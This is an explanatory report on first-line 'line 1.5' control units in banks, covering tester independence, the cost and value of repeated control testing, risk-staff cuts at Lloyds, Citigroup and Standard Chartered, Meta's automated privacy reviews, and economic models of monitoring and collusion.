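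### Approvals that only look independent

In October the head of payments wants to raise the approval threshold to £2 million so that payments go out faster. Her proposal to the bank's operations committee includes the line "Reviewed and approved by Payments Risk and Control". That control unit reports to her, so its approval shows only that people inside the payments business agree. Committee members could easily mistake it for an independent opinion.

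A similar problem arises if the specialist who designed the new amendment rule also tests it in July. At 1LoD's 2022 event, attendees wanted more first-line testing but also wanted to "avoid marking our own homework". Their example was a business that operates a surveillance control and also signs off the alerts that control produces. In a poll at the event, more than half of firms had only partially assessed and reduced the conflicts built into first-line control roles.

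Banks can avoid most of the confusion with little effort. The person who designs a control should not be the one who tests it, and a change to the threshold should go to the risk function as well as to the unit. Approvers should also label each approval with their line, so that when the committee sees "1B" it at least knows that nobody outside the business has looked at the proposal.

### Business information security officers and security champions

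Technology departments have similar roles. A business information security officer is a security specialist assigned to one part of a company. She applies the company's security rules to that part's systems and explains its problems to the central security team. In the payments business, she might help decide which clerks can amend a payment and check that managers revoke access for people who leave.

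As with other control staff, her place in the three lines depends on whom she reports to. If she reports to a central security team, she resembles embedded second-line staff only at a bank that puts that team in the second line.

A security champion is usually a software developer who takes on some security work for her own team. She looks for risky designs early, helps her colleagues use security tools, and calls in the central team when a problem is beyond her. Unlike a control specialist, she also builds the product, so she is an ordinary member of the first line with an extra duty. She might have spotted that the payments software compared the amount with the threshold only at entry. But she has the same deadlines as her colleagues, and they may come to think that security is her job and not theirs. A change recorded as having passed "security review" may have had only a quick look from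 the champion.

It is hard to measure whether champions make software safer. Teams that volunteer for a champion scheme probably care more about security already, so comparing them with other teams would make the scheme look more effective than it is. Counting the flaws each team reports could make it look less effective, because a good champion finds more of them. A fairer test would introduce champions in randomly chosen teams first and count the flaws that outsiders later found in every team's software.

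The available results cover only the time spent on compliance work. Pike describes a $180 billion US bank that in 2019 linked its managers' assessments of their security controls to New York's cybersecurity regulation. He reports that managers took less time to confirm compliance and staff took less time to collect evidence, but he gives no figures for either and does not say whether the bank had fewer security failures.

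### Automating the assessments and the tests

Automating a control is different from automating a test of it. When the payments software blocks a £1.2 million payment until it has a second approval, that is an automated control. A program that searches each night for large payments released without a second approval is an automated test. Protiviti points out that once a bank has automated a control, it can also automate the testing, and then needs fewer testers.

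In 2022, half of the attendees at 1LoD's event estimated that less than 25% of the controls in their area were automated, though the poll was informal and is now old. Some leading banks had already replaced the periodic self-assessment with a daily one. The head of one first-line team described ranking risks each day using data on the bank's own losses and on events elsewhere. An industry platform also pooled risk assessments and control details from more than a dozen large banks, so that each could see what it had missed. Such a platform might have alerted the payments unit to the risk of amended payments before its own staff noticed it.

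By April 2025, speakers at the 1LoD event thought annual or periodic testing was no longer enough, because money now moves within seconds. One said AI could scan records of issues and events for common themes, so that staff would not have to read them all. Another had used generative AI to sort several years of regulators' actions into the bank's own risk categories and look for trends in locations and fines. The event report describes tools that scan regulations in this way as still at an early stage.

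Automated tests can avoid sampling error, because a program could check all 2,000 payments in March as easily as 60. The OCC notes that examiners cannot rule out exceptions altogether unless they test the whole population.

The program would still repeat any mistake in the tester's definitions. If it selected payments by their amount at entry, it would miss all 90 amended payments every month and report that every large payment had a second approval. Poor data would also cause errors, and a first-line controls head complained in 2022 that "rubbish in, rubbish out" was the main barrier to using more advanced technology. Even with perfect data, the program could show only that somebody had clicked "approve". A tester would probably have to ask the approver whether she had checked the account number.

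## Duplicated checks and the cost of an extra layer

When the control unit, the risk function and the auditors all test the second approvals in the same year, payments staff have to find the same kind of records three times. Complaints about line 1.5 usually start with this repetition, but critics also object to the paperwork and the number of people such units employ. A bank can have any one of these problems without the others.

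### Testing the same control again

Haddon and Harper broadly favour line 1.5, but one drawback they list is that its work "may be duplicated across the second and/or third lines". *Who’s on first, what’s on second, who’s covering third?*, an article by the Australian consultancy Rhizome, describes duplicated first- and second-line roles as "not an efficient allocation of resources".

The nearest thing to data comes from RMA's 2020 survey, in which 22% of respondents said their first line performed second-line duties, such as stress testing or writing risk policies, and 44% said their second line did first-line work. Examples of the latter included drafting procedures, repairing gaps in controls and reviewing who had access to which systems, and respondents repeatedly mentioned control testing and risk assessments. When RMA asked which practices had not worked as well as intended, the answers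 included "duplicative task/control testing", but RMA does not say how many respondents gave it.

The two percentages measure crossed duties, meaning work that one line does but respondents think belongs to another. RMA did not ask about business control units, so the percentages don't measure their effect. They don't measure duplication either. If the risk function tests the second approvals because nobody in payments does, it is doing another line's work, but the bank still tests only once. Giving the head of payments a control unit would put the test where RMA thinks it normally belongs. The bank would duplicate the test only if the risk function also kept testing.

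Defenders of line 1.5 reply that the unit's tests are meant to let the second line do fewer of its own. But the second line may not cut back. Sankey, the former Institute of Operational Risk chair, said in *The three lines of defence* that it often "wants to grab too much land to prove its usefulness". If it hands over its tests, it may also have to justify keeping its testers to the finance department.

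### Forms and meetings

The complaint about paperwork is best documented in a McKinsey paper by Beck, Heidegger and colleagues. *Managing non-financial risk in banking* reports that many banks feel they are "drowning in parallel risk-identification and assessment processes". It lists seven such processes, including separate assessments of compliance, conduct, IT and emerging risks. These often use different categories, templates and software, and the same few people have to answer all of them. A head of payments might therefore record misdirected payments as a processing error on one form, as fraud on another and as harm to customers on a third, and then have to explain in a meeting why her three ratings differ.

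Haddon and Harper call the result "assurance fatigue". In 2013, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards said that much of the three lines system had become a box-ticking exercise in which "processes were followed, but judgement was absent" (quoted in Rhizome).

These criticisms are only partly about line 1.5. The Commission was criticising the whole model, including the fact that risk, compliance and audit officers lacked the status to challenge front-line staff, a problem that shorter forms would not fix. Most of the assessments on McKinsey's list come from second-line functions, each of which wants its own. Beck and colleagues recommend control units as a solution, with one dedicated unit replacing the operational risk, compliance and control staff scattered around a division. The head of payments, for example, would then explain her process once, and the unit would give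 each department the information it needed. McKinsey has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells such reorganisations, but the suggestion is sensible as long as the departments agree to stop sending their own forms.

Bankers in *The three lines of defence* made a weaker argument, that box-ticking varied from bank to bank and that even a bank that did it purely to satisfy its regulator got some benefit, which they did not specify. A bank can check whether its assessments are useful by asking which decisions they changed in the past year. If the head of payments completed seven assessments and none mentioned that clerks could amend payments after entry, several of them were probably unnecessary.

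### A top-heavy first line

*The three lines of defence* also reports a complaint from dealers that putting risk controllers in the first line "has been costly" and has left it "top-heavy". The dealers liked the aim of making front-office staff think like risk managers but objected to the cost, and some bankers doubted that attitudes had changed much in return. Haddon and Harper add that the money for a unit may come out of the budgets of the second and third lines, which would leave the bank with more testers in the business and fewer independent people to check them.

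Supporters answer that failures are expensive. Beck and colleagues estimate that the top ten banks lost close to $200 billion between 2008 and 2012 from non-financial risks such as fraud, misconduct and failed processes. They count at least 17 incidents that each cost more than $1 billion.

Such losses are so large that a unit would pay for itself by preventing only a few. Suppose the ten people in the payments unit cost £100,000 each a year, or £1 million in total. If they reduce the annual chance of a £50 million loss from 4% to 2%, they save the bank an average of £1 million a year, which equals their cost.

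No bank could observe that reduction, because the loss would happen about once in 25 years at 4% a year and about once in 50 at 2%. A head of payments who has gone five years without such a loss can't tell whether her control unit prevented one. The industry's losses show how much a bank can lose, but not that control units would have prevented any of them.

### What three rounds of testing cost

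Suppose a bank has 200 controls, tests each one four times a year and spends six hours on each test. One team then needs 200 × 4 × 6 = 4,800 hours a year. If the control unit, the risk function and internal audit each run every test, the total is 14,400 hours. At 1,600 working hours per person a year, the bank needs nine full-time testers instead of three.

The bank could instead have the control unit test everything, the risk function repeat 20% of the tests, and internal audit repeat 10%. The repeats take 960 and 480 hours, which brings the total to 6,240 hours, or slightly less than the work of four testers. That is 57% fewer hours than full triplication would take. These numbers are invented, and real tests take anywhere from a few minutes to several weeks, but the proportions would be the same for any number of controls.

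The calculation leaves out the time of the people whose work the testers examine. If payments staff and their colleagues spend two hours finding records for each test, full triplication takes another 4,800 hours away from their own work. No control budget includes those hours, which may be one reason banks tolerate them.

### When a second test is worth having

The case for repeating a test depends on how many faults the first one misses. Suppose each test finds 80% of faulty controls. If a second team has the same 80% chance of finding each fault the first team missed, it finds 80% of the remaining 20%, or another 16%, which brings the total to 96%. In general, *k* independent tests that each find a share *p* of faults together find a share of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so three tests find 99.2%.

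Each further round of tests finds fewer faults for the same number of hours. One round of 200 tests takes 1,200 hours. If 10 of the 200 controls are faulty, the first team finds 8 of them on average, at 150 hours per fault. The second team spends another 1,200 hours to find 1.6 of the remaining 2, at 750 hours each. The third finds 0.32 more, at 3,750 hours each. It may be worth spending 750 hours to discover that large payments can leave the bank without approval, but it would be hard to justify the same effort for a control on office supplies.

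All of this assumes that the tests are independent, and two tests of the same control often aren't. If the payments tester had picked her sample by the amount at entry and the risk function had reused her list, both would have missed the amended payments, and the second test would have confirmed the first without adding any evidence.

Most repeated checks probably fall between these two cases. If the second team finds a share *q* of the faults the first team missed, the two teams together find *p* + (1 − *p*)*q* of all faults. With *p* at 80%, a *q* of 80% gives the 96% above. A reviewer who draws her own sample but accepts the first team's definition of a failure might have a *q* of 25%, which gives 85%. When *q* is zero, the total stays at 80%.

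| Who tests | Hours a year | Faults found in one round if tests are independent | Faults found if later teams reuse the first team's evidence and judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control unit only | 4,800 | 80% | 80% |
| Control unit, with the second line repeating 20% and audit 10% | 6,240 | about 85% | 80% |
| All three teams test everything | 14,400 | 99.2% | 80% |

The table also shows that cutting 8,160 hours of repeated checks lowers detection from 99.2% to about 85% if the three teams worked independently. If they were copying each other, the bank loses nothing by cutting the repeats.

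A bank that wants a useful second test should therefore make it different from the first. The second team could get the payments directly from the system and decide for itself what counts as a failure before reading the first team's conclusions. It could also use another method, such as asking approvers what they checked. Timing can also make a test different, even if the two tests look identical on a schedule. If engineers changed the payments software in August, a September test covers the changed software, which a March test could not.

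### Removing the duplication

The simplest remedy is to agree on one tester for each control. Beck and colleagues suggest that the first line should normally run the everyday controls while the second line monitors how well they work, with more intensive checking where the risk is greater. For the second approvals, the bank would name the control unit as tester, and the risk function would stop scheduling its own full test. One team's mistaken definition could then go unnoticed for longer, so a bank would be wise to keep a second, independent test for the few controls whose failure could do serious damage.

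Another remedy is reliance, in which one team uses another's results after checking a sample of them. This is the arrangement that takes 6,240 hours. But a clean sample is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the control unit has missed 2 faulty controls out of 200, and the risk function retests 40 controls at random. If each retest has an 80% chance of spotting a fault, the risk function will find at least one of the two only about 30% of the time. The rest of the time, it may wrongly conclude that the unit's work is sound.

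The risk function can improve its chances by choosing the 40 less randomly. It could retest controls that the unit passed even though the bank recorded losses or near misses in the same process. It could also give the unit's testers records containing failures it already knows about and see how many they find. Neither method would deal with a tester who finds a fault but keeps quiet because her manager would dislike the finding.

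Auditors have had conflicting advice about how much to rely on other teams' work. Haddon and Harper think a good line 1.5 lets internal audit rely more on the second line. But *The three lines of defence* describes an earlier revision of the British code for auditors in financial services, under which auditors were to put less emphasis on the work of risk, compliance and finance when reporting to the board. That change could strengthen their independence. The two positions are compatible if auditors use other teams' results to decide where to look and then form their own view of the controls that matter most.

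Shared records save time without removing any tests. If all three teams use one list of controls and one store of evidence, payments staff need to find each record only once. Beck and colleagues say that leading banks with an integrated framework for the first two lines have reduced their control costs, though they give no figures. But a mistake in a shared record reaches all three teams. A process map without the amendment step, for example, would mislead the unit, the risk function and the auditors. It is safer for the teams to share raw records and interpret them separately.

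Banks can also merge units, as TIAA did when it replaced specialists in separate businesses with a central team. Three businesses with ten control staff each might manage with 20 in total, because they need only one head, one testing method and one reporting system. The merged team would know each business less well, and might not notice, for example, that payments clerks can amend a payment after entering it. Merging therefore works better for standard controls that many businesses share, such as removing system access when people leave, than for controls specific to one process.

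The last option is to cut staff. A bank can save money this way without working out which tests are duplicates, so this option is the most likely to remove something useful by accident.

### Banks that cut risk staff

Several large banks have cut or planned to cut risk and control staff since 2024, but published accounts don't identify a line 1.5 unit among the losses. The closest case is Lloyds Banking Group in Britain, where about 175 permanent roles were in jeopardy, 150 of them in the risk division, according to the Financial Times' *Lloyds Bank axes risk staff after executives complain they are a blocker* (2024). The bank also planned to create 130 jobs for specialists in risk and technical subjects, and put the net reduction at around 45. The 150 roles were roughly 4% of its risk teams, which had about 3,600 people.

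An internal review at Lloyds found that risk management was a "blocker to our strategic transformation". In a memo, the chief risk officer, Stephen Shelley, said two-thirds of executives thought risk management was blocking progress, and that people were frustrated by "time-consuming processes". He wanted clearer roles and a faster pace, beginning with non-financial risks.

The executives' opinion is hard to interpret because risk staff question their plans, and many executives would feel blocked by good challenges as well as by pointless forms. A more informative review would have counted how many delays led to a safer product and how many led only to an extra sign-off.

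Mark Brown, general secretary of the independent BTU union, said Lloyds was "throwing the baby out with the bathwater" and warned that the consequences could be catastrophic. He noted that the bank was part of an industry-wide investigation into car finance, for which it had set aside £450 million. Unions usually oppose job cuts, and the lending under investigation predates this reorganisation. Still, the investigation is a reminder that cutting risk staff can seem to save money for years before a bank learns what it missed.

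The cuts at Citigroup may reflect the end of temporary work. Butcher reports in *This could be good news for Citi people* that the bank made several rounds of cuts in 2026 and that, anecdotally, many fell on risk, compliance, regulatory reporting and fraud detection. She gives no number for risk or control staff. Citigroup had hired thousands of people to do the work required by its 2020 consent order, the agreement with its regulator that followed the failures in its front-line units. That work was nearing its end, and the bank also hoped to save money with AI. If its controls are now repaired, the bank can reasonably let some of these people go, but it still needs enough testers to notice if the controls fail again.

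Standard Chartered announced much larger cuts in May 2026, for a different reason. It said it would remove more than 15% of the roles in its corporate functions, about 8,000 jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Standard Chartered Cutting 8,000 Jobs as AI Focus Accelerates* (2026). The chief executive, Bill Winters, denied that this was cost cutting and said the bank was in some cases replacing "lower-value human capital" with investment. Corporate functions include far more than risk and control, and PYMNTS does not break down the total.

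None of these banks gave duplication as its main reason for the cuts. Lloyds came closest, complaining of slow processes and unclear roles. The cuts show that banks are willing to reduce risk and support staff, but they are weak evidence that line 1.5 was wasteful.

### Meta's automated product reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has said more than these banks about how it wants software to replace manual checks. Human reviewers used to carry out almost all of its privacy and integrity reviews, checking whether a new feature might expose personal data, harm children or spread false information. A product team could not release an update to billions of users until the reviewers agreed. This power to hold back a launch made them more like a bank's second line than a control unit.

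In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments (*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*). According to internal documents they obtained, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People review a project if it involves new risks or if the product team asks them to.

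Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human experts for new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But according to the documents, the company was considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Both can be true, because a sensitive area may contain many routine decisions. Someone still has to sort the routine cases from the hard ones, though, and in the documents much of that job went to the product team.

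Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, objected to NPR's account. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said in an interview described in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said staff were writing down in advance the decisions that needed no discussion, such as rules for deleting data, so that software could apply them every time. The software would refer anything it flagged or had no rule for to a person.

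Part of this dispute is about the word "decision". If people write a rule and software applies it to 10,000 products, Sherman can say that people decided and NPR can say that nobody looked at the products. The more important disagreement is about human review, which was the final step in Sherman's example but would no longer be the default according to NPR's documents.

Critics worried mainly about the questionnaire. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts", and that Meta did not judge them mainly on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He accepted that automation could streamline reviews, but thought their quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, by the American privacy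 group EPIC, argues that reviewers need to know several disciplines and how people will actually use a product.

Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She told Allyn and Bond that automated systems could reduce "duplicative efforts", though people would have to keep them in check. She is probably right about cases in which several reviewers ask a team the same question about the same data. But if only one person outside the product team reviewed a feature, removing that reviewer removes the second check. The AI system is not a full substitute if it relies on the team's own answers. If a team forgets to mention that its feature shares users' locations, it will get an instant decision that doesn't take the sharing into account.

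Meta's privacy teams might lose authority to delay launches, according to a February 2025 report by the news site The Information, cited by the market research company EMARKETER. In October 2025, Meta reportedly laid off more than 100 people from its privacy and risk teams (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). Michel Protti, the executive in charge, told staff that Meta had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process". The company also merged one of the affected teams into a new group for regulatory compliance programmes, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*.

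In March, Protti (2026) gave Meta's account of the results in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. The company carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. AI fills in documents, scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing it, and in most cases does a "first pass", which experts then check. Protti says the outcomes are dramatically better but gives no figures for harmful launches, missed risks or review times.

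A Reuters report gives some reason to doubt such confident claims. Paul (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, reports that Meta called off planning for a second wave of layoffs in 2026. By then staff were in open revolt, and internal data suggested that AI agents were not producing the productivity gains the company had hoped for. Her report covers the whole company, so it does not show that the risk reviews went badly.

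Audits of the automated decisions could settle much of the argument. If there are 20,000 reviews a year, the low end of "tens of thousands", and 90% are automated, software would handle 18,000. If it wrongly cleared 1% of those, 180 products or updates would go out with risks that a good reviewer would have caught. To rule out an error rate that high with 95% confidence, auditors would need to check 299 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, according to the sampling formula for control tests. They would also have to examine each sampled product, because an auditor who read only the questionnaire would miss whatever the product team left out.

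## How reporting lines, pay and access affect independence

A product team can leave a fact out of a risk questionnaire by accident, but a control tester who finds a failure and leaves it out of her report has probably thought about who will read it. Banks try to protect testers by making them "independent", though a tester can be independent in some ways and not others.

### The parts of independence

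A tester's independence is easier to check by asking who has power over her and her findings. Who hires her, rates her work, sets her pay and can dismiss her? Who sees a finding first, and is that person allowed to edit it? If the finding is serious, who can stop the activity it concerns?

In her draft report, the tester rated the finding about the 90 amended payments "high". If the head of payments reads the draft first and may change it, the risk function could receive a report with the finding rated "medium" and never learn that the tester disagreed, even if nobody threatened her.

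Most of the answers depend on reporting lines. A solid line runs to the manager who sets a person's objectives, pay and career prospects, and a dotted line runs to a manager who is only informed or consulted. The table compares four ways to place the tester and gives the likely result of each if the bank makes no special rule. Under full second-line membership, she belongs to the central risk team and the head of payments has no formal authority over her.

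| Question | Solid line to the business | Solid line to the business, dotted line to risk | Solid line to risk, dotted line to the business | Full second-line membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires and dismisses her? | Head of payments | Head of payments, after consulting risk | Risk function, after consulting the head of payments | Risk function |
| Who rates and pays her? | Head of payments | Head of payments, with an opinion from risk | Risk function, with an opinion from the head of payments | Risk function |
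| Who sees a finding first? | Head of payments | Head of payments | Both, at about the same time | Risk function |
| Who may edit it? | Head of payments | Head of payments | Risk function | Risk function |
| Who can stop the activity? | Head of payments | Head of payments, perhaps under pressure from risk | Head of payments, or risk if it has that power | Head of payments, or risk if it has that power |
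| How easily does she get information? | Very easily | Easily | Fairly easily | With more effort |

A dotted reporting line to the risk function gives a tester in the payments unit less independence than it seems to. If the tester's bonus can vary by £20,000 and the risk function's opinion counts for 20% of the decision, the head of payments still controls £16,000 of that amount. The dotted line is more useful if it entitles the risk function to the tester's first draft, because the risk function can then see any edits made to it.

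If the tester's solid reporting line runs to the risk function, the business no longer controls her pay or dismissal, and she becomes embedded second-line staff. She still depends on the head of payments to invite her to meetings and warn her about what is coming, so she has some reason to stay on good terms.

None of these arrangements gives the tester or the risk function the power to stop a payment, which a bank has to grant separately. *Managing Risks* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2012) describes how independent reviewers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the part of NASA that builds planetary spacecraft, set the reserves of money and time that each project must hold. An extension of an earlier mission needs a financial reserve of 10% to 20%, while a completely new component might need 50% to 75%. The laboratory has deferred or cancelled projects that could not cover their reserves, so the reviewers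 can affect a design even when they fail to persuade its engineers.

The business has the advantage in the last row of the table. Pike says a 1.5 line benefits from being part of the first line when it comes "cap in hand for data or resources", and that such requests can be more complicated when they involve the second line. This is plausible, because staff are more likely to explain an awkward workaround to a colleague than to someone who might report it.

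### Why a manager may tell a strict monitor less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models this intuition mathematically, with a chief executive and a board of directors that advises and monitors him. He likes the advice because it helps him choose a better project, but he dislikes the monitoring because the board may impose a project of its own. The board does both jobs better when it has more information, and much of that information comes from him. If he tells the board more, he gets better advice but is more likely to lose control of the decision.

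A more independent board finds it less costly to overrule him, so for any given information it does so more often. Let *I* stand for the board's independence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *V₀* be the executive's uncertainty about the best project if he keeps his information to himself, *V₁* the smaller uncertainty that remains after informed advice, and *b* the value he puts on staying in control. He shares his information if

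*V₀* − *V₁* + *I* × *V₁* × (*V₁* − *b*) ≥ 0.

He gains *V₀* − *V₁* from better advice. Once the board knows what he knows, the chance that it takes over rises by *I* × *V₁*. If it takes over, he loses *b* but gains *V₁* from the board's better-informed choice. When *b* is larger than *V₁*, each increase in independence makes sharing what he knows less attractive.

In the model, *V₀* is 1/12. If *V₁* is 1/36 and *b* is about 4.03, the gain from advice is 1/18, or 0.056, and the expected loss from interference is 0.111 × *I*, where *I* is the board's independence. The executive therefore shares his information with any board whose independence is 0.5 or less, and tells a more independent board nothing.

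More independent boards can therefore intervene less often. With these numbers, a board with independence of 0.5 learns what the executive knows and takes over the decision 1.7% of the time. A fully independent board from which he withholds information takes over only 0.7% of the time, and then has to guess which project is best. In the final version of the paper (*Journal of Finance*, 2007), Adams and Ferreira conclude that "management-friendly boards can be optimal".

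The head of payments faces a similar choice. She might tell her own control specialist that clerks amend payments after entry, because she would like help fixing it, but not tell a risk officer who could respond by suspending large payments until the fix is ready.

Friendly monitors are not always best, even in the model. An executive who cares little about control will be open with a fully independent board. If he cares about it very much, he may talk only to a board so friendly that shareholders do better with a strict one that learns what it can without him.

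The argument also depends on how much the monitor needs the manager's cooperation. If the tester can get the list of amended payments directly from the payments system, the head of payments can't hide them by telling her less. But a verbal agreement between clerks and a supervisor to skip the account check on busy days leaves no record, and the tester will probably hear about it only if somebody trusts her.

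Adams and Ferreira find that the two-board system used in some countries, with one board to advise and the other to monitor, avoids the problem. The executive can confide in the advisers, and shareholders lose nothing by making the monitors more independent. A bank with a friendly control unit and a strict risk function has a similar arrangement, which is perhaps the best theoretical argument for line 1.5. However, the unit becomes a second monitor if it reports every conversation to the risk function, so the arrangement works only while the head of payments believes that the unit will not pass on everything she tells it.

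### What silence is worth

A monitor who hears more helps the bank only if she reports what matters. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studies coalitions between people at different levels of an organisation. In the version he published in 1986, an owner hires a supervisor to report on a worker, and the supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the worker would like to hide. If hiding it is worth more to the worker than reporting it is to the supervisor, both can gain by agreeing to keep quiet, at the owner's expense.

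The condition for preventing this is short. Let *G* be what silence is worth to the business, *k* the share of that gain that can reach the supervisor as favours, and *R* what honest reporting is worth to her. She gains nothing by keeping quiet if

*R* ≥ *k* × *G*.

For example, suppose silence about a failed control is worth $100,000 to a business, which can pass 30% of that to the supervisor. For her to report the failure, honest reporting must be worth at least $30,000 to her. Its value to her can include a bonus for good testing, a better reputation with the risk function, and her own sense of duty, minus anything she loses by annoying her manager.

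The share is below 100% because a business cannot openly pay a tester to hide a failure. It has to use a generous rating, a promotion or a pleasant assignment, which cost the business more than they are worth to her. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) notes that Tirole's 1992 model takes such losses as given. The paper argues that they depend on how much is at stake, which seems right for banks. At the same 30%, hiding a $10 million failure might be worth $3 million in favours, but a head of payments would struggle to give a tester anything close to that without somebody asking why.

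The supervisor's choice also depends on the chance, *q*, that someone discovers her silence, and on the penalty, *P*. The condition becomes *R* + *q* × *P* ≥ *k* × *G*. If the risk function repeats 20% of the tests and each repeat finds 80% of failures, *q* is 16%. With a penalty of $50,000, the expected penalty for silence is $8,000, so honest reporting needs to be worth only $22,000. But a tester who hid a failure can claim that she missed it, and the bank may find it hard to prove otherwise.

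A bank could raise *R* by paying testers for each failure they report. In Tirole's model this has a drawback when the supervisor dislikes risk, because her income then depends on whether there was anything to find. A real tester could also fill her reports with trivial failures, which would worry the bank more.

Testers can also keep a problem quiet by not looking for it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts a payment to stop monitoring altogether. A tester could do this without lying, by postponing the test of second approvals or by selecting payments by their amount at entry because she knows that nothing will turn up. A rule against editing findings would not help, since there would be no findings to edit. The risk function would have to approve the test plan and ask about tests that never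 took place.

The two theories conflict on how close the tester should be to the business because they address different problems. If a bank mostly lacks information about how work gets done, it should worry more about frightening managers into silence. If the tester already has the information but the bank never hears about it, the more likely problem is that she is too close to the business. The second approvals involve both problems, since the tester may need a clerk to tell her about amendments but can count the affected payments herself.

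### What happens to people with two masters

The best studies of people in this position are about accountants. A business unit controller prepares figures that the unit's managers use to make decisions and head office uses to check on those managers. Like a control tester, she works alongside people whose performance may look worse because of her reports.

In *Balancing the dual responsibilities of business unit controllers*, Maas and Matějka (2009) surveyed 134 controllers. Companies often hope to get more reliable figures by emphasising the controller's duty to head office. Controllers in the survey tended to report more role conflict (incompatible demands from different people) and more role ambiguity (uncertainty about what the job requires) when this duty was emphasised more. Both were related to misreporting of data in the business unit.

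The likely explanation is that even when a company stresses the controller's duty to head office, the unit's managers still want favourable figures and control much of her working life. She then has to disappoint either head office or the managers, and may decide to tolerate a small distortion in the figures.

However, a survey at one point in time can't show that the emphasis caused the misreporting, because head offices may have stressed this duty in units whose figures they already distrusted. Misreporting is also hard to measure by asking people who might have taken part in it. The result is a good reason to doubt that adding a dotted line will make a tester more honest, but it isn't enough to conclude that the line will make her less honest.

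*Why Business Unit Controllers Create Budget Slack* (Hartmann and Maas, 2010) describes an experiment, a method that makes cause and effect easier to separate. Hartmann and Maas asked 136 management accountants to imagine being business unit controllers under pressure from managers to create budgetary slack, or targets the unit can easily meet. They tested whether controllers who had taken part in the unit's decisions were more likely to give in.

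Being involved in decisions made accountants more likely to give in to the pressure if they scored high on Machiavellianism, a measure of willingness to manipulate others for personal gain, and less likely if they scored low. *Why business unit controllers bias accounting figures*, which reports the same experiment, argues that involvement and social pressure are neither necessary nor sufficient for biased figures.

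Such opposite effects can disappear in an average. Suppose involvement raised the share who gave in from 30% to 50% in one group and lowered it from 30% to 10% in another group of the same size. The overall share would stay at 30%, and a bank that looked only at the total would think involvement made no difference. (These percentages are invented.)

The experiment suggests that working inside the business does not necessarily compromise a tester's independence. A conscientious tester may use what she learns there to resist pressure. But the accountants in the experiment were responding to an imagined manager, who could not block a promotion or make their jobs unpleasant. A real tester could face much stronger pressure. A bank cannot rely on personality tests to find people who will withstand it, because candidates who are good at manipulation may also be good at giving the desired answers.

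Kaplan and Mikes, drawing on ten years of field research at several companies, describe JP Morgan Private Bank, which embedded risk managers in its business in 2007. These risk managers reported both to business executives and to a central, independent risk function. They sat with portfolio managers, who invest clients' money, and asked how proposed trades would perform in bad conditions.

One of these risk managers, Gregoriy Zhikarev, described portfolio managers who proposed three trades without realising that all three added to the same type of risk. "Nine times out of ten" the portfolio manager did not want that, and the two of them redesigned the trades. Closeness helped in these cases, where the portfolio manager wanted the same thing as the risk manager and lacked only the analysis.

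Independence matters more when the portfolio manager understands the risk and wants to take it anyway. Kaplan and Mikes do not say how conversations with such managers ended. They warn that the chief danger is that embedded risk managers "go native" and become "deal makers rather than deal questioners". They say the company's senior risk officer, and ultimately its chief executive, are responsible for preventing this.

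The article's broader evidence is weaker. It says that risk managers at the banks that failed in the financial crisis had limited access to senior management and the board, and that executives routinely ignored their warnings. By contrast, it says, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase had strong risk functions and came through well. The article makes this comparison in hindsight, when survivors' risk functions tend to look strong. JPMorgan disclosed a large trading loss in May 2012, a month before the article's date.

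More recent evidence about bank risk staff is mainly cases and opinions. At the 2025 event that 1LoD reported on, one speaker said some first lines had created "a second 2nd line within the business". A panellist wanted the second line to get involved earlier in business decisions but thought it would be hard to be "an advisory partner and a policeman at the same time". This is the same role conflict as in the survey of controllers, but in people whose solid line runs to the risk function. Moving the solid line therefore makes it clearer who decides a person's pay, but does not settle whether her job is to help the business or to check on it.

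*Stepping into the unknown* describes a company that used both independent and embedded risk managers. This avoids asking one person to fill both roles, but it requires a larger risk function.

### Which staff the pay rules cover

Regulators have tried to weaken the link between a business's results and the pay of the staff who check that business. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, said banks should pay risk control staff independently of the business areas they oversee. European Union law now requires banks to base control staff's pay on the objectives of their own function, regardless of the results of the business they control. A board committee oversees the pay of the most senior risk and compliance officers.

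The EU's definition of a control function largely leaves out line 1.5. A 2021 regulation, which sets out which bank employees the stricter bonus rules cover, defines a control function as one that is independent of the business units it controls, such as risk management, compliance or internal audit. The ten people in the payments control unit do not fit this definition because they report to the head of payments. The definition therefore excludes the unit's testers even though the business sets their pay, which it does not do for compliance officers.

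Some senior first-line control officers may also come under the stricter bonus rules for staff whose work has a material effect on the bank's risks. Those rules require banks to delay part of these staff's bonuses and, in some cases, take money back. They discourage reckless decisions, but they do not stop a head of business from setting a control officer's performance rating.

American regulators worded their 2010 guidance differently, saying that banks should not base the bonuses of risk management and control staff substantially on the financial results of the units those staff review. Read literally, this depends on what an employee reviews, not on her department, so it could cover a tester in payments. But it is only guidance, and a bank may argue that a first-line employee helps manage the business rather than review it.

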